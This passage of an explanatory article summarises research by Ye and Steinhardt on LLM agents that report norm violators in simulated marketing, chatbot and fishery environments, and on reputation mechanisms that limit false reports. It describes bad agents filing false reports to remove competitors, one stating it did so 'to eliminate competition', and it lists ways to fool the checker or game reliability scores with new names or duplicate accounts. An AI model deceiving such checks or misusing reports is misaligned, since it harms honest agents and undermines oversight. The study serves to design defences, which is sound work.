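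Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what each agent stood to gain. If 32 marketing agents share 64 votes, they average 2 votes each. Removing any one of them raises the average for the rest to about 2.06, whether or not the removed agent followed the norms. The gain is tiny, but an agent loses nothing by reporting. In the fishery, the gain depends on which agent is removed. The lake can replace at most 225 fish per round, so an agent that takes 100 uses almost half of the largest sustainable catch. Removing it leaves ten times as many fish for the others as removing an agent that takes 10. The most harmful competitor is also the one breaking the norm on sustainable fishing, so even a selfish agent has good reason to report it.

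In the transcripts that Ye and Steinhardt checked, their automatic judge flagged 55 per cent of agents in the fishery and 56 per cent in the chatbot environment, where reports were mostly false. A higher rate of violations would make even random reports more accurate, but it does not seem to explain why reports were more accurate in the fishery. Part of the reason may be that fishing agents saw everyone's catch, while marketing agents saw only the 4 to 16 most popular posts.

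A self-interested agent could also gain from false reports in the fishery. Two agents could each take the maximum of 100 fish every round without exhausting the lake, so an agent that planned far enough ahead would benefit from removing careful fishers too. The fine-tuned agents didn't do this, but a second kind of bad agent did. Ye and Steinhardt created it by prompting a model to win at all costs and telling it that the environment was zero-sum. These agents filed so many false reports that the fishery collapsed within three rounds. In the other two environments, the same prompt increased false reports only modestly, but they rose to the fine-tuned agents' level when the prompt also hinted at misusing the reports.

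Some fine-tuned bad agents stated their motive in their written reasoning. One wrote that it was a good idea to report sellers of similar products "to eliminate competition". This is selfishness rather than spite, since the agent lost nothing by reporting and expected to gain. In the chatbot environment, the instructions may have encouraged such tactics by telling agents to consider their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent deserved a report. However, good agents received the same instructions.

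### Which reports should count?

Ye and Steinhardt then looked for a better way to decide which reports should lead to removal. The simplest change was to have a small language model check each report by comparing the target's recent actions with the norms. Only a clear violation led to removal. This helped, but every report required a check, and an agent could keep filing false reports without losing anything.

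A stricter version also removed any agent whose report the checker rejected. This deters false reports, but it punishes a mistake as severely as a lie. It also removes good agents when the checker is wrong.

The remaining mechanisms keep a record of how reliable each reporter has been. If the checker has confirmed v of an agent's reports, its reliability is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty)

where the penalty depends on f, the number of reports that the checker has rejected. A new agent has a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the target, and the system checks the target once the score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough. After a single rejected report, an agent's reliability drops to 1/2 or lower, and it needs support from others to trigger a check.

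The table compares three ways of setting the penalty. The middle column gives the reliability of an agent with five confirmed and five rejected reports. The last column shows how many false reports an agent could include among 300 without ending up below its starting reliability.

| Penalty | Reliability after five confirmed and five rejected reports | False reports possible among 300 |
|---|---|---|
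| Equal weights: f | 7/13 = 0.54 | 100 |
| Heavier weight on false reports: 3f | 7/23 = 0.30 | 42 |
| Escalating: 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f) | 7/53 = 0.13 | 9 |

If true and false reports carry equal weight, an agent can protect its reliability by filing two true reports for every false one. A heavier weight on false reports raises the ratio to six to one. If the penalty escalates, no fixed ratio is enough, because each false report takes more true reports to offset than the one before it.

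Ye and Steinhardt tested five mechanisms in 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with four kinds of bad agent, one fine-tuned and three prompted. Their score measures how well a mechanism removes violators while sparing agents that follow the norms. Random removal scores 1, and higher is better. The first three columns of results are for fine-tuned bad agents.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Worst of 12 settings |
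|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes its target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove rejected reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability with equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Escalating penalties came first in four of the 12 settings and first or second in 11. Removing rejected reporters came first in five settings. In all five, the prompts had hinted at misusing reports or openly ordered it, so the bad agents filed enough false reports to be easily identified. Against fine-tuned chatbot agents, removing rejected reporters did worse than removing agents at random. Escalation is safer for a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect, because it reduces the influence of agents that file false reports but never removes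 them for it. It also required less checking than the simple checker in 8 of the 12 settings.

Small differences between these scores mean little. When the researchers repeated some of the tests with four seeds instead of eight, escalation's score in the marketing environment rose from 2.76 to 3.40.

All the mechanisms except the first depend on the checker, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test attacks on it. The checker reads the reporter's stated reason, so a skilful liar might write one that misleads it. Its mistakes also affect reliability scores, so if it repeatedly rejects an honest agent's true reports, escalating penalties will silence that agent sooner than equal weights would.

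The checker also needs norms written in advance. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had no such list, because their group's norms emerged from the agents' own punishments. A checker in such a group would have no independent standard for judging a punishment unjustified. If enough malevolent agents punished the same harmless behaviour, the others might learn to treat it as an offence.

Ye and Steinhardt divide agents into good and bad, which leaves out agents that break a norm only occasionally. Permanent removal may be too harsh for these agents, and Ye and Steinhardt suggest testing milder penalties, such as temporary suspension or reduced visibility.

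Their agents also couldn't join late or return after removal, which protected the reliability scores from two older attacks. Otherwise, an agent with a reliability of 0.13 could return under a new name and start again at 0.67, and an agent with two accounts, each at 0.5, could trigger a check without anyone else's support. A lower starting score would make new names less useful, but then a true report from a single newcomer would no longer trigger a check.
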